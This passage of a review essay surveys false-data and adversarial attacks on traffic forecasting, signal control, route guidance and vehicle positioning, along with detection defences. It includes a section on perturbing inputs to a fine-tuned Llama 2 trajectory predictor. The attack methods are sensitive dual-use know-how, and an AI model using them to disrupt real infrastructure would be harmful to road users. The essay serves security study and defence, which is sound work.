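A milder example from a Bay Area freeway is more worrying. The true speed was 68.1 mph, and the attacker lowered the readings from 68.7 to 58.6. A forecaster that just repeated the latest reading would have predicted 58.6, but the undefended network predicted 31 mph. A five-mile drive would seem to take 9.7 minutes instead of 4.4.

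The choice of sensors again made little difference. In tests of the conventional attack, picking sensors at random did better than picking them by saliency in three of four cases. So did picking the sensors with the most links, which requires only a map of the network. Seeing more of the network did help the attacker. Attacks through a surrogate model of a different type from the target increased the error for every pair of models, though less than white-box attacks did. Zhang concludes that operators can't rely on keeping the model secret.

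### Training on attacks or detecting them

Zhang compared a new defence, VetTraffic, with two kinds of adversarial training, one on conventional bounded attacks and the other on the false slowdown itself. VetTraffic starts with a forecaster trained on the false slowdown and adds a detector, which compares each reading with those upstream and downstream and checks for unnatural changes over time. A small additional network uses the detector's output to adjust the reading before it reaches the forecaster. The forecaster stays fixed and the additions initially have no effect, so training changes the forecasts only where the detector helps.

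The table gives the error on the attacked corridor for some of the combinations, in mph for the first four rows and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4. The attacker had full knowledge of each defence.

| Forecaster and data | No defence | Trained on bounded attacks | Trained on false slowdowns | VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, Bay Area | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Graph WaveNet, Los Angeles | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
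| STTN, Los Angeles | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| STAGGCN, Los Angeles | 105.0 | 97.2 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| STGCN, PeMS-D4 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |

Training on bounded attacks gave larger errors than no defence in 5 of the 15 combinations, which supports Zhang's claim that robustness to one attack may not carry over to another. But the same training gave the best result of all for STTN on PeMS-D4, so this isn't a general rule. VetTraffic beat training on false slowdowns in 13 combinations and did not reduce accuracy on clean data, though its errors under attack were still several times the normal ones. On the freeway it predicted 60.3 mph, compared with 53.9 mph for training on false slowdowns alone.

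Zhang also claims that detection generalises where adversarial training doesn't. The evidence is a test with the same type of attack, extended to sensors two or three links from the corridor. VetTraffic still performed best, but its error with STGCN in the Bay Area rose from 12.6 to 32.8 mph as the attack widened, nearly as steeply as the error without the detector.

The detector flagged 62–100% of attacks and none of the slowest quarter of genuine readings. This also casts doubt on how realistic the false slowdowns were, and on Zhang's argument that a forecaster can't learn to reject them without rejecting real congestion too. On the freeway, the detector reacted partly because the false readings were too smooth. A harder test would use an attacker with a better model of congestion, and would include genuine but unusual events such as crashes, which Zhang accepts might set off the detector.

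An attacker who tried to avoid suspicion raised VetTraffic's error on the Bay Area data only from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 80 had a larger effect, raising the error from 5.1 to 23.8, so the standard 40-step results understate what an attacker could do with more steps.

Any defence that compares a sensor with its neighbours relies on the neighbours' readings being genuine. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) left the target sensor's readings unchanged and altered only those of other sensors. This lowered the detectors' F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed anomalies, by 36–50% on average.

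### Language models that predict trajectories

Test-time attacks also work on a forecaster that takes text as input. In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, Wang and Liu (2025) attacked a version of Meta's open language model Llama 2 that they had trained further on German motorway data. The model takes a text description of a car and the vehicles around it, then predicts the car's position over the next four seconds and whether it will change lanes.

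The attacker could change one number about one surrounding vehicle, such as its speed, by up to 10%. The search started with five candidate changes and, over about ten rounds, combined them at random and kept those that made the prediction worse. It needed no gradient and only a few dozen queries. The position error after four seconds rose from 0.70 to 0.90 m, and the F1 score for lane changes fell from 92 to 81. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect.

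A smaller model was less accurate before the attack but lost less accuracy, so the two performed about equally under attack. Training the model to explain its reasoning before answering raised its normal F1 score to 95 and kept it at 88 under attack. Wang and Liu suggest that the explanation makes the model rely less on any single number. Differences of a few hundredths of a metre in their results probably mean little, since random changes happened to reduce the error from 0.70 to 0.66 m.

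The search also scored each candidate against the car's actual path, which an attacker on the road would not know until four seconds later. The attacker could use the model's unaltered prediction instead, as in the attack by Liu and colleagues, but would still have to finish all the queries before the surrounding traffic changed.

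## Falsified data in signal control and route guidance

A signal controller that calculates green times from reported traffic can replace the trained model at the lower level as the system that responds to false data. Drivers can also fill this role, since each looks for the fastest road and their choices together produce an unplanned traffic pattern.

For signals, let q be the true traffic, q̂ the reported traffic and g the green times. The attacker's problem is to

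maximise D(g∗(q̂), q) over all q̂ in Δ,

where g∗(q̂) minimises C(g, q̂) over the green times that the junction allows.

D is the delay to real vehicles, and C is the quantity the controller is designed to minimise, such as the total queue. The controller uses the reported traffic, but the queues depend on the true traffic.

### Green times calculated in advance

A fixed-time traffic signal does not respond to live traffic, but its schedule is calculated from measured flows. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering*, studied an attacker who falsifies those measurements. According to a figure they cite, 90% of US signals run on fixed schedules.

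The lower level gives each stage, a set of movements that have green together, a share λ of the signal cycle. It makes the sum of the shares as small as possible while serving all the reported traffic. If each movement has green in only one stage, this means

λc ≥ f for every movement,

where f is the reported flow and c is the flow that the movement could carry with permanent green. The shares must add up to less than 1, because the signal also loses some time whenever it changes.

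Suppose two streets cross, each able to carry 30 vehicles a minute on green. Their flows are 12 and 9 vehicles a minute, so they need green for 0.4 and 0.3 of the time. If the signal loses 12 seconds per cycle, the shortest workable cycle is 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 seconds. An attacker who reports the flow of 12 as 6 cuts the first street's share of green time to 0.2. The street can then discharge only 6 vehicles a minute while 12 arrive, so its queue grows by 6 every minute. Exaggerating the second street's flow to 15 does less harm, because the cycle lengthens to 120 seconds and drivers wait longer, but both streets still clear.

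Falsifying one sensor may not be enough to cut a stage's share of green time as far as an attacker wants. Suppose two movements with flows of 8 and 6 run in the same stage, and each could carry 32 with continuous green. The stage then needs a green share of 8/32. Understating the larger flow can lower this only to 6/32, because the other movement still needs that much. To cut the share further, the attacker has to falsify both readings.

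In the attack modelled by Ghafouri and colleagues, the attacker knows the road network and the timing method, and can falsify a limited number of sensors. The false flows must be consistent, with as much traffic leaving each road between junctions as entering it. The attacker may want to maximise the total shortfall in service across the network, deprive one lane of service, or bring chosen movements below a target service rate with the smallest possible change to the data. All three problems are strongly NP-hard, and the researchers solved them by branch-and-bound.

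The attack was tested on a model of central Nashville with 15 junctions, 104 movements and about 15,000 vehicles an hour. Falsifying about 21 sensors, a fifth of the total, caused up to 4,000 vehicles an hour to accumulate. Eight measurements appeared in 83–98% of the worst attacks, and five of those were at junctions on 8th Avenue. A city that can secure only some of its sensors could start with the ones that supply these measurements.

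The figure of 4,000 is a rate of queue growth, not a delay. It may be too high because the objective compares the service at each junction with the normal flow there, even when a queue upstream is holding traffic back. If two junctions in a row each serve 6 of 12 vehicles a minute, the objective gives a total shortfall of 12, but only 6 vehicles a minute reach the second junction, which serves them all. The queues would also keep growing only if an engineer left the bad schedule in place.

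### Signals that respond to live data

In 2018, researchers at the University of Michigan simulated attacks on two kinds of responsive traffic signal. An actuated signal keeps a light green while detectors at the stop line still register enough traffic. An adaptive signal uses radio reports from vehicles to estimate the delay under different timings and chooses the best. The attacker could add vehicles to the data or remove them, up to a limit.

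The researchers tried every combination of attacked movements at a single junction, 80 for the actuated signal and 30 for the adaptive one. This was certain to find the worst attack among those tried, but not necessarily the worst possible. Adaptive control was far more robust, which they attributed to its use of data from the whole approach instead of only the stop line. One attack on the actuated signal reduced delay by 5% because it hid vehicles in the left-turn lanes, which shortened their green time and left more for the busier lanes. An actuated signal doesn't minimise delay, so false data can accidentally improve its timing.

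They also modelled six actuated junctions along a road in Ann Arbor. Trying all 87,440 attacks on up to four movements took 14 hours on 20 processor cores. A greedy search, which adds the most harmful movement one at a time, needed 148 simulations and found an attack that caused almost as much delay. The most harmful single attack hid the westbound traffic at one junction. The westbound green light then ended as early as the rules allowed, and the queue spread back through the junctions behind it until it blocked side streets. *Vulnerability analysis and defense framework for the cybersecurity of a traffic control system*, an article in the trade magazine Roads & Bridges, puts the increase in delay across the network at about 200%.

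Other studies examined attacks on I-SIG, a traffic signal controller developed in a US Department of Transportation programme. I-SIG reduced total vehicle delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, according to the project page *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing congestion attack on emerging connected vehicle based traffic signal control*, analysed attacks by someone who knows the controller's source code. In that study, false data from a single vehicle made traffic flow 23.4% worse, enough to reverse the controller's benefits, according to Wang and colleagues' transport survey.

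In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) assumed that the attacker doesn't have the code. I-SIG solves a two-level problem. The outer level decides how long the main street or the side street keeps the right of way, and the inner level divides that time among the individual movements. An exact attack would add a third level.

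The attacker avoids this by observing 2,206 of the controller's decisions over 30 simulated hours and fitting decision trees, which predict green times through a series of yes-or-no questions about the traffic. The number of approaching vehicles and the expected arrival time of the last one were enough to predict the controller's main decisions to within about 3% on average. When the trees controlled the lights, total delay was only 1.5% higher than with I-SIG. The attacker then looks for the false vehicles that would change the predicted green times the most, instead of maximising delay directly, although the largest change in timing is not necessarily the most harmful.

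| Controller | Attacker's knowledge | False data | Worst effect on total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuated, one junction | Enough to simulate the junction | Vehicle counts at the stop line | About six times the normal delay |
| Adaptive, one junction | Enough to simulate the junction | Vehicle counts on the approaches | +34% |
| Actuated, six junctions | Enough to simulate the road | Vehicle counts for one movement | About +200% |
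| I-SIG, one junction | A learned copy of the controller | One false vehicle per decision | +19% |
| I-SIG, one junction | A learned copy of the controller | Up to ten false vehicles per decision | +23% |

The last two rows don't show how harm grows with the number of false vehicles, because the first attack falsified arrival times and the second falsified counts. Both increases are relative to I-SIG without an attack. If I-SIG had first reduced delay by 26.6%, as it did on real roads, a 19% increase would still leave delay 13% below its original level. Huang and colleagues also trained and attacked their copy at a single level of demand, so the copy might predict less well when traffic changes. They suggest operators could add random variation to the timings to make the controller harder to copy, but this would make the lights less efficient when nobody is attacking.

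### Controllers that learn from experience

Some newer signal controllers use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is higher when queues and delays are shorter. At regular intervals, the controller reads the reported traffic and chooses from a fixed set of safe light settings.

As with a trained forecaster, the controller's parameters are fixed once training ends, but its choices also affect later traffic. A false report changes the lights, which changes the real queues and so the later reports. The attacker therefore has to plan a sequence of reports. If the operator keeps training the controller on live data, false reports can also distort its reward.

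Wang and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a group of vehicles increased travel times by coordinating false reports to a learned controller. They also describe a 2022 attack that used reinforcement learning to decide how quickly to add fake vehicles. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) argues that earlier work often assumed unrealistically powerful attackers. It considers one person at the roadside with minimal information about the traffic in a lane they can see and no access to the controller's model.

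### Drivers as the lower level

Drivers choose their own routes, with no central controller. Each driver wants a short journey, but traffic on a road slows as more drivers choose it. In 1952 John Wardrop described the state, now called a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching routes.

Suppose ten units of traffic choose between two roads, and each road takes 10 minutes plus its flow. At equilibrium, five units use each road, both roads take 15 minutes, and the total travel time is 150. An attacker now makes road 1 look 4 minutes slower than it is. Drivers move to road 2 until the two roads appear equally fast:

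14 + x₁ = 10 + x₂, with x₁ + x₂ = 10.

This gives flows of 3 and 7. Both roads appear to take 17 minutes, but road 1 really takes 13. The true total travel time is 3 × 13 + 7 × 17 = 158, a rise of 5.3%. Drivers on road 2 could save time by switching, but they can't tell this from the information they have.

A false report can also reduce congestion. Suppose ten units of traffic can use either road A, which takes as many minutes as it has units of traffic, or road B, which always takes 10 minutes. All ten use road A, since it is never slower than road B, and their total travel time is 10 × 10 = 100. If an attacker makes road A look 5 minutes slower, half the drivers move to road B and the total falls to 5 × 5 + 5 × 10 = 75. The false report corrects an inefficiency created by the drivers' own choices. An attacker who wants congestion therefore has to predict the new equilibrium, because moving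 drivers at random could improve traffic.

If each road's travel time depends only on its own flow and rises with it, the equilibrium also solves a convex optimisation problem. This problem minimises the sum, over all roads, of the area under each road's travel-time curve from zero to its flow. The attacker's lower-level problem therefore has the same mathematical form as a learner's, although no driver is trying to minimise this sum. The equilibrium flow on each road is unique, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which solution will occur, as they would have to with a deep network.

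### The poisoned Wardrop equilibrium

In *On Poisoned Wardrop Equilibrium in Congestion Games*, Pan and Zhu (2022) treat the attacker as the leader and the drivers as followers. The attacker falsifies data on road flows and on travel demand between each origin and destination. The resulting traffic pattern is the poisoned Wardrop equilibrium.

In their model, the attacker moves reported traffic from one road to another without changing the total. In the first example, the attacker might make half of the traffic on road 1 appear to be on road 2. If all ten units actually use road 1, the reported flows are 5 and 5, so both roads appear to take 15 minutes. Road 1 actually takes 20 minutes, and road 2 would take 10. The total travel time is 200. An operator who only checked that the reported flows add up to ten would find nothing wrong.

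Economists measure the cost of selfish route choice by the price of anarchy, the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. It is 1 for the two identical roads and 100/75, or 4/3, for roads A and B. Pan and Zhu's poisoned price of anarchy divides the true total at the poisoned equilibrium by the lowest total possible without an attack. The attacker minimises

½‖F − I‖² + ½‖M − I‖² − γ × (poisoned price of anarchy).

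The matrices F and M describe how the attacker redistributes the reported flows and demand. Both equal the identity matrix I if the attacker changes nothing, so the first two terms penalise large falsifications. A larger γ gives disruption more weight relative to concealment.

Pan and Zhu find the gradient of this objective by differentiating the equilibrium's KKT conditions, much as Mei and Zhu did for a learner. In the first example, making road 1 look d minutes slower gives flows of 5 − d/2 and 5 + d/2, and a total of 150 + d²/2. The flows change in proportion to d, but the increase in the total is proportional to d², so a small falsification does very little harm and doubling it quadruples the harm. A gradient search that starts from honest data would not move, because the total has zero slope at d = 0.

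At d = 10 everyone has left road 1, and increasing d further has no effect. The flows have a kink there, as the queue model's slope does when it reaches its bound. Pan and Zhu's theorem excludes such points, so their summary should make the same exception when it calls the poisoned price of anarchy continuously differentiable.

### The evacuation study

The researchers tested the attack on a standard test network with 76 road links, modelled on Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Each day for a month, 34,200 people had to travel from four danger zones to ten shelters. The attacker didn't know the gradient, so it estimated it by trying small random changes and observing the total travel time. After 15 days the poisoned price of anarchy was above 4, and by day 20 it had settled at about 3.6. Four links carried far more traffic than they were built for.

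Pan and Zhu compare their results with a known ceiling of 4/3 on the ordinary price of anarchy. That ceiling applies when travel times rise linearly with flow, but the simulation used a formula that raises flow to a power. With the usual fourth power, the ceiling is about 2.15. A ratio of 3.6 would still mean the total was at least two thirds higher than at the equilibrium without an attack.

But the ratio may not compare the same journeys. The attacker can shift demand between origins and destinations, and the model calculates the poisoned equilibrium for the shifted demand, while the optimum in the denominator uses the true demand. Part of the increase could therefore come from longer trips instead of worse routes. Pan and Zhu take the levelling-off as a sign that the search had found a stationary point, but they shrank the search's steps over time, which would flatten the curve even if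 it had not found one.

### Reinforcement learning for network-wide attacks

An equilibrium is a poor description of traffic that changes from minute to minute. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Eghtesad, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates traffic step by step. At every junction, vehicles take the route that currently looks fastest. At each step, the attacker can change the apparent travel times on all the roads, up to a limit on the total change. The attacker's goal is to keep as many vehicles as possible on the road for as long as possible.

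A formula for the best attack is impractical because a false delay affects where vehicles will be many steps later, and therefore which false delays will work then. Adding a few seconds to a road's apparent travel time also has no effect until another route looks faster, when every vehicle in that group switches at once. The derivative of route choice with respect to the false delay is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switch, so an implicit gradient would not show the attacker how to adjust the delay.

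With reinforcement learning, an attacker needs only a simulator that can be run repeatedly. The learner tries different false delays, observes how many vehicles are still travelling, and learns to estimate the long-term effect of each choice. A single learner struggles when it must choose a delay for every road at every step in a large network, such as the standard road model of Chicago, which has 2,950 links. Several learners can each handle one district, but they then compete for the shared budget.

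Eghtesad and colleagues solved this with a hierarchy of learners. One learner divides the budget among the districts, and a local learner in each district divides that district's share among its roads. Both layers belong to the attacker, so they are not the two levels of the bi-level problem. The simulator models the drivers' response.

On the Sioux Falls network, split into four districts, the attack increased total travel time by 50%. The hierarchical method did 10–50% better than the alternatives, depending on the budget. The alternatives included a general-purpose learner for the whole network and a greedy rule that put the largest false delays on the most popular roads. In some cases, the greedy rule reduced total travel time, as the false report about road A did.

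Reinforcement learning gives no upper bound on the damage, although the paper's stated aim is to find worst-case attacks. The researchers also used only one random seed and one network with dense traffic. They planned to train competing learners to detect such attacks, an approach that *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) takes up.

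### Whether drivers believe the report

Both routing studies assume that drivers see the false information and act on it. Eghtesad and colleagues cite a survey of about 3,300 people in which false text messages and road signs significantly changed the routes people chose. The survey supports the assumption for some drivers, but the harm also depends on what other drivers do.

In the two-road example, suppose half the drivers believe the false report and the rest know the true travel times. The believers all take road 2 and the others all take road 1, so the flows are still 5 and 5 and the attack has no effect. If 60% believe the report, the flows are 4 and 6 and the total is 152. The total reaches the full 158 only if at least 70% believe it.

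Drivers who ignore live information offer much less protection. If half the drivers split evenly between the roads out of habit, the other half, who believe the false data, can still shift the flows to 3 and 7. A second, accurate source of travel times can therefore protect even people who don't use it, but persuading some drivers to ignore their navigation app may achieve nothing.

### Whether the system adapts and traffic settles

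A navigation service that times its users would find that journeys on road 1 take 13 minutes, not the reported 17. It could then correct its estimate, unless the attacker also falsifies the new measurements. Similarly, traffic engineers can recalculate a signal schedule when queues keep growing. Studies that hold the system's rules fixed are therefore more reliable for short attacks than for long ones.

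An equilibrium model has the opposite limitation, because drivers need time to reach equilibrium. If one unit of traffic changes roads each day, the total in the two-road example rises from 150 to 152 on the second day and reaches 158 on the third. An attack that ends after one day does a quarter of the predicted daily harm. Pan and Zhu let the attacker change the false data several times a day and assume that traffic reaches a new equilibrium each time. They leave the behaviour of traffic before it settles to future work.

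Drivers can also overreact. If all ten units move to road 2 as soon as it looks faster, the total jumps to 200. Road 1 is then empty and looks faster, so everyone moves back the next day, and the total stays at 200. These swings would continue even after the false reports stopped.

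## False vehicle positions in practice and checks by trusted sensors

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart loaded with 99 smartphones slowly along an empty street in Berlin. Every phone was running Google Maps, which showed the street in red, its colour for a traffic jam. Zhu and colleagues cite this stunt as evidence that attacks on real traffic services are possible, though they note it is unclear which model Google uses.

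Weckert did not optimise anything, and the phones reported their true positions as they moved slowly along that street. The mistake was to count each phone as a separate vehicle. A filter that checked the phones' positions would not have caught this, but a detector in the road would have, because it would have counted no cars.

In a 2014 experiment, researchers at the Technion in Israel misled another navigation app, Waze. They created many fake drivers with false positions, which made the app show traffic jams that didn't exist and change its recommended routes. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many users. The attack relied on the number of fake drivers and didn't use bi-level optimisation.

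Wang, Hong and Ban (2022), in *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction*, distinguish three kinds of interference with satellite positioning. Jamming drowns out the weak satellite signals, replay retransmits old ones, and spoofing imitates them so that a receiver calculates a position the attacker has chosen. Jamming can disrupt transport without affecting any learned model, and spoofing affects a model only if the false positions reach it, for instance when a traffic forecaster uses vehicle reports.

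Some spoofing attacks require predicting how the victim will respond. FusionRipper, a research attack from 2020, targets the software that combines readings from position sensors in automated cars. Its designers tuned the size and growth of the false offset to that software, and reported success rates above 90% against systems such as Baidu's Apollo.

Wang's dissertation lists other transport incidents, but in most of them attackers took control of software or devices, as in the remote takeover of a Jeep in 2015. One entry describes attackers sending a fleet of autonomous delivery trucks into Manhattan at three miles an hour. It is almost certainly fictional, because no such fleet was operating when the cited source appeared in 2018.

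### The formal attacker and the real one

Weckert needed only a handcart and a lot of phones, but the attackers in most formal studies need far more knowledge and access, which Wang and colleagues criticise in their transport survey. Many studies assume that the attacker knows the logic of the traffic signals or how travellers will respond to a fake jam. Some also assume that an attacker can easily alter detectors and control settings. In practice, several organisations may handle the same training data, and any of them might notice a crude change. Services such as Google Maps also filter out some false reports.

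Another criticism is that studies often leave out the attacker's motive. Someone who wants to extort money or avoid a toll needs a particular effect, which a higher average error may not produce. Real attackers also risk prosecution. Traffic keeps changing, so false data calculated for last month's flows and signal timings may not work today.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless defend worst-case studies as a way to find weak points and decide what to protect first. The Nashville study of fixed-time signals did this for the city's traffic sensors. Another reason to assume a fully informed attacker is that a system that withstands one will also withstand a less informed attacker with the same access.

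That argument holds only if the study found the worst attack, and most transport studies use local search, which can miss it. The argument also applies only to attacks within the perturbation budget. The attack on the queue estimate, for example, made small changes to the reports of existing vehicles. Weckert knew much less than that attacker, but he added 99 apparent vehicles, which such a budget doesn't allow.

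### Impact times likelihood

Risk is impact multiplied by likelihood, so a frequent prank can pose a greater risk than a rare disaster. Suppose a prank delays drivers by 20 hours in total and happens ten times a year, for an expected loss of 200 hours a year. An attack on a city's signals might cause 50,000 hours of delay. If its probability is 0.1% a year, the expected loss is 50 hours, which is less than the prank's, but at 1% it is 500 hours, which is more. A simulation can estimate the delay from an attack, but not its probability.

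The survey by Wang and colleagues rates the impact and likelihood of attacks as high, medium or low, based on a 2002 guide from NIST. Impact is high if it includes deaths, serious injuries or very costly losses. Likelihood is high if attackers have the motive and the means, and existing safeguards don't work. The survey rates satellite spoofing, false data sent to signals that use vehicle reports, and attacks on traffic estimation and prediction as high on both measures. It rates attacks on fixed-time signals as medium on both, and attacks on software that combines several position sensors as high impact and low likelihood.

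Wang and colleagues call these ratings tentative, with good reason. Their table rates the likelihood of bi-level attacks on traffic estimation as high, but their discussion suggests it is only medium, because the attacker's model may describe the system poorly. The ratings are also words, which can't be multiplied, so the scale gives no way to tell whether high impact with low likelihood is worse than medium on both.

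Better data would help, but most of these attacks exist only in research, so there are few past cases to count. Wang and colleagues knew of only one study that had assessed the risk of such attacks on transport. An earlier scoring method relied on a database of flaws in general software, which has little to do with false traffic data. Wang and colleagues recommend that agencies and companies share records of attacks, and that researchers test attacks in the field and in more realistic simulations.

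### Checking a car's position against the roadside

The same research group has also developed defences that compare data from vehicles with data from a source the attacker supposedly can't alter. The 2022 study by Wang and colleagues applies this idea to satellite positions.

A car in that study tracks its position with a program called an extended Kalman filter. Ten times a second, the filter uses motion sensors to calculate how far the car has moved. Once a second, it compares its position estimate with the GPS position and moves the estimate part of the way towards it. This corrects the small motion sensor errors that add up over time.

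Slow spoofing exploits this correction. Suppose the filter always moves halfway towards the GPS reading, the motion sensors are perfect, and the attacker shifts the GPS position by 1 m after one second, 2 m after two seconds, and so on. At the first false reading, the gap between the GPS position and the filter's estimate is 1 m, and the correction leaves the estimate 0.5 m out. The next gaps are 1.5 m and 1.75 m, and they never reach 2 m. After ten seconds the estimate is 9 m out, but a detector that raises an alarm at a gap of 2 m has not gone off.

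The defence adds roadside units that broadcast their own coordinates over an encrypted link. A car uses signal strength to estimate its distance from a unit, then combines several such distances with its own movement to calculate its position, with a reported error of less than 1 m. When the car is out of range, it continues from its last roadside position using only the motion sensors. In the example, this second estimate stays correct, so after ten seconds it differs from the GPS reading by 10 m, which makes the attack obvious.

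Real motion sensors drift, so the car can't treat every gap between position estimates as an attack. Wang and colleagues trained an isolation forest on drives without spoofing. Its inputs are the gap between GPS and the filter, the gap between GPS and the roadside-based estimate, and the uncertainty of that estimate. If it raises an alarm, the car ignores GPS and resets the filter to the roadside-based position, because the filter may already have used some false readings.

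The researchers tested the method on 53 simulated trips in central Seattle and on recorded trips by 15 real vehicles. In both cases, software simulated the sensors, the roadside units and the attacks. One attack shifted the GPS position by a constant 4 m, about the width of a lane. The other started with a shift of about 1 m, which grew by 7% a second to reach 3.9 m after 20 seconds. The table gives results for the simulated trips. A perfect detector would have an F1 score of 1.

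| Detector | F1, constant shift | Position error | F1, growing shift | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of single readings | 0.56 | 5.7 m | 0.47 | 5.7 m |
| Running total of gaps | 0.69 | 4.5 m | 0.21 | 4.6 m |
| One-class support vector machine, no roadside data | 0.70 | 5.0 m | 0.48 | 5.0 m |
| One-class support vector machine with roadside data | 0.83 | 0.4 m | 0.72 | 0.4 m |
| Isolation forest with roadside data | 0.86 | 0.4 m | 0.78 | 0.4 m |

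The fairest comparison is between the two support vector machines, because they are the same kind of detector, one with the roadside data and one without. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the roadside data rather than the choice of algorithm. The older methods also never reset the filter, so their position errors persisted after the attack ended.

The small position errors reflect both detection and routine resets. Within 500 m of a roadside unit, the car resets its position whether or not there is an alarm. With units 1,500 m apart, that covers two thirds of a straight road. On the recorded trips, the isolation forest missed a third of the false readings in the growing attack, but the position error was still only 0.17 m. In the simulation, with the units moved 2,000 m apart, the share of false readings the isolation forest caught in the growing attack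 fell from 84% to 65%. About a quarter of its alarms in the main simulated tests were false.

### If the roadside data are false

The method assumes that nobody can falsify the roadside data or the motion sensors. If an attacker does falsify the roadside data, the defence can make matters worse, because the false position goes straight into the filter and the detector may then reject genuine GPS readings that differ from that position.

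Encryption reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the car infers its distance from signal strength, which can change even if the encrypted message stays the same. The group's survey rates false information in roadside data as high in impact and medium in likelihood. If the car treated both sources as unreliable, it could detect a disagreement between them, but it would need a third source to determine which one was wrong.

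### Checking a queue estimate against wired detectors

In 2024 Wang, Wang and Ban, in *Infrastructure-enabled Defense Methods against Data Poisoning Attacks on Traffic State Estimation*, applied the same idea to the queue estimate at a traffic signal. Their trusted source is a loop detector, a wire in the road that registers vehicles above it. They assume the detector is safe from attack because it sends its data by cable.

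A loop detector records how long each vehicle stays above it and how much time passes before the next one. Wang's dissertation explains how software combines these times with the signal's record of red and green to look for sudden changes in the flow. These changes mark when a queue reaches the detector or starts to clear, and the software calculates the queue's length from them. An isolation forest then compares this length with the estimate from vehicle reports over three signal cycles, since random errors are unlikely to produce a large gap three times in a row. If it raises an alarm, the software uses the detector's estimate instead.

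The method also tries to identify the falsified vehicles. It fits the queue model to many random subsets of the reports, keeps the fit whose queue estimate is closest to the detector's, and flags the vehicles whose reports are far from that fit.

In the earlier five-vehicle example, an outlier filter couldn't tell the falsified fifth vehicle from the genuine fourth. If a loop detector gives the true value of 50 seconds, the fifth can be identified as false, because leaving it out gives exactly 50, while leaving out the fourth gives 58.1.

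The results improved a great deal between the dissertation and the 2024 study:

| Result | 2023, simulated | 2024, simulated | 2024, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacked cycles found | 60% | 96% | 95% |
| Queue error before correction | 18% | 26% | 54% |
| Queue error after correction | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| Share of falsified vehicles found | 21% | 92% | 74% |

Wang and colleagues don't explain the improvement. The attacks in 2024 caused larger errors, so they may have been easier to spot. The 2024 F1 score of 0.87 for tagging vehicles in recorded traffic also looks wrong, because the other reported figures imply 0.81. In the dissertation, performance depended heavily on the quality of the vehicle data. When the reported travel times had more random error, the F1 score for detecting attacks fell from 0.59 to 0.33, and correction reduced the queue error by only 9%.

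The dissertation also compares the defence with statistical methods that use only the vehicle reports. TRIM and Huber regression failed against small attacks but reduced the error significantly when the attack was large. RANSAC hardly helped. With the loop detectors, the error rose only from 4.5% to 7% as the attack grew.

If an attacker controls the detectors, the comparison again helps the attacker. Suppose the loop detector in the example falsely indicates 58 seconds. The best-matching subset of four vehicles now leaves out the fourth vehicle, so the method keeps the false report and flags an honest driver. This concern is realistic because other studies, including the one in Nashville, assume an attacker who can falsify traffic sensors.

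Where a reliable detector exists, the signal could use it instead of vehicle reports. The reports matter most at junctions without one, but the check doesn't work there. Tagging partly solves this problem, because a vehicle flagged at one junction can receive extra scrutiny at the next. When the researchers checked vehicles at two junctions, the share of falsified vehicles they found rose by about 30%.

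### Where to put the sensors

*Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (Yu, Thorpe and colleagues, 2024) studies a planner who routes traffic through a network while an attacker falsifies the reported flows. The planner has limited sensing resources, such as the flight time of surveillance drones, and must decide which roads to check. The planner also has a list of possible attack types, each of which specifies an average false flow and a random variation for every road.

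The planner only needs to know enough about the attack to choose good routes, not its exact type. Yu and colleagues therefore calculate the best routing for each type of attack as if the planner knew which one was under way. They then group the types whose best routings are similar, measuring similarity by the total difference in flow across the routes.

Suppose the planner can use road 1 or road 2. One attack exaggerates traffic on road 1, another exaggerates traffic on road 2, and ten others each exaggerate traffic in a different northern district that neither route passes through. The northern attacks all have the same best response, so they form one group, and each of the other two attacks forms its own. There are 21 pairs of attacks from different groups. A sensor on road 1 separates 11 of these pairs, while a sensor in one northern district separates only 2. Sensors on both roads separate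 all 21, so the planner doesn't need any in the north.

Real readings vary, so Yu and colleagues give each area a score for every pair of attacks from different groups. For attacks p and q, the score is the sum over the area's roads of

(μₚ − μ_q)²/(σₚ² + σ_q²),

where μ is the average false flow and σ its typical variation. The score is high if the two attacks would look very different there. The planner then solves a mixed-integer problem in which a variable for each area is 1 if the planner checks it and 0 if not. The aim is to make the total score of the least distinguishable pair as large as possible within the budget. If several choices tie, the planner takes the one with the highest average score.

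Once the sensors report, the planner uses the true flows on the checked roads. For the other roads, it averages over the possible attacks, giving more weight to those that better match the sensor readings.

The researchers tested the method on a model of Anaheim, California, with 914 road links and 27 postcode areas. They defined 27 attacks, one for each area, and eight possible routes between two pairs of origins and destinations. Attacks in most areas had no effect on the best routes, so the 27 attacks formed only five groups. Checking five areas brought the cost of travel close to the lowest possible, but checking five random areas could leave it much higher, depending on the attack.

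The attacks in this test were very easy to recognise. According to the printed figures, each one added false traffic averaging 30 times a road's capacity, varying by only a tenth of that capacity. Any basic plausibility check would reject such a report. The test is therefore better evidence for the choice of areas than for the method's ability to tell subtle attacks apart.

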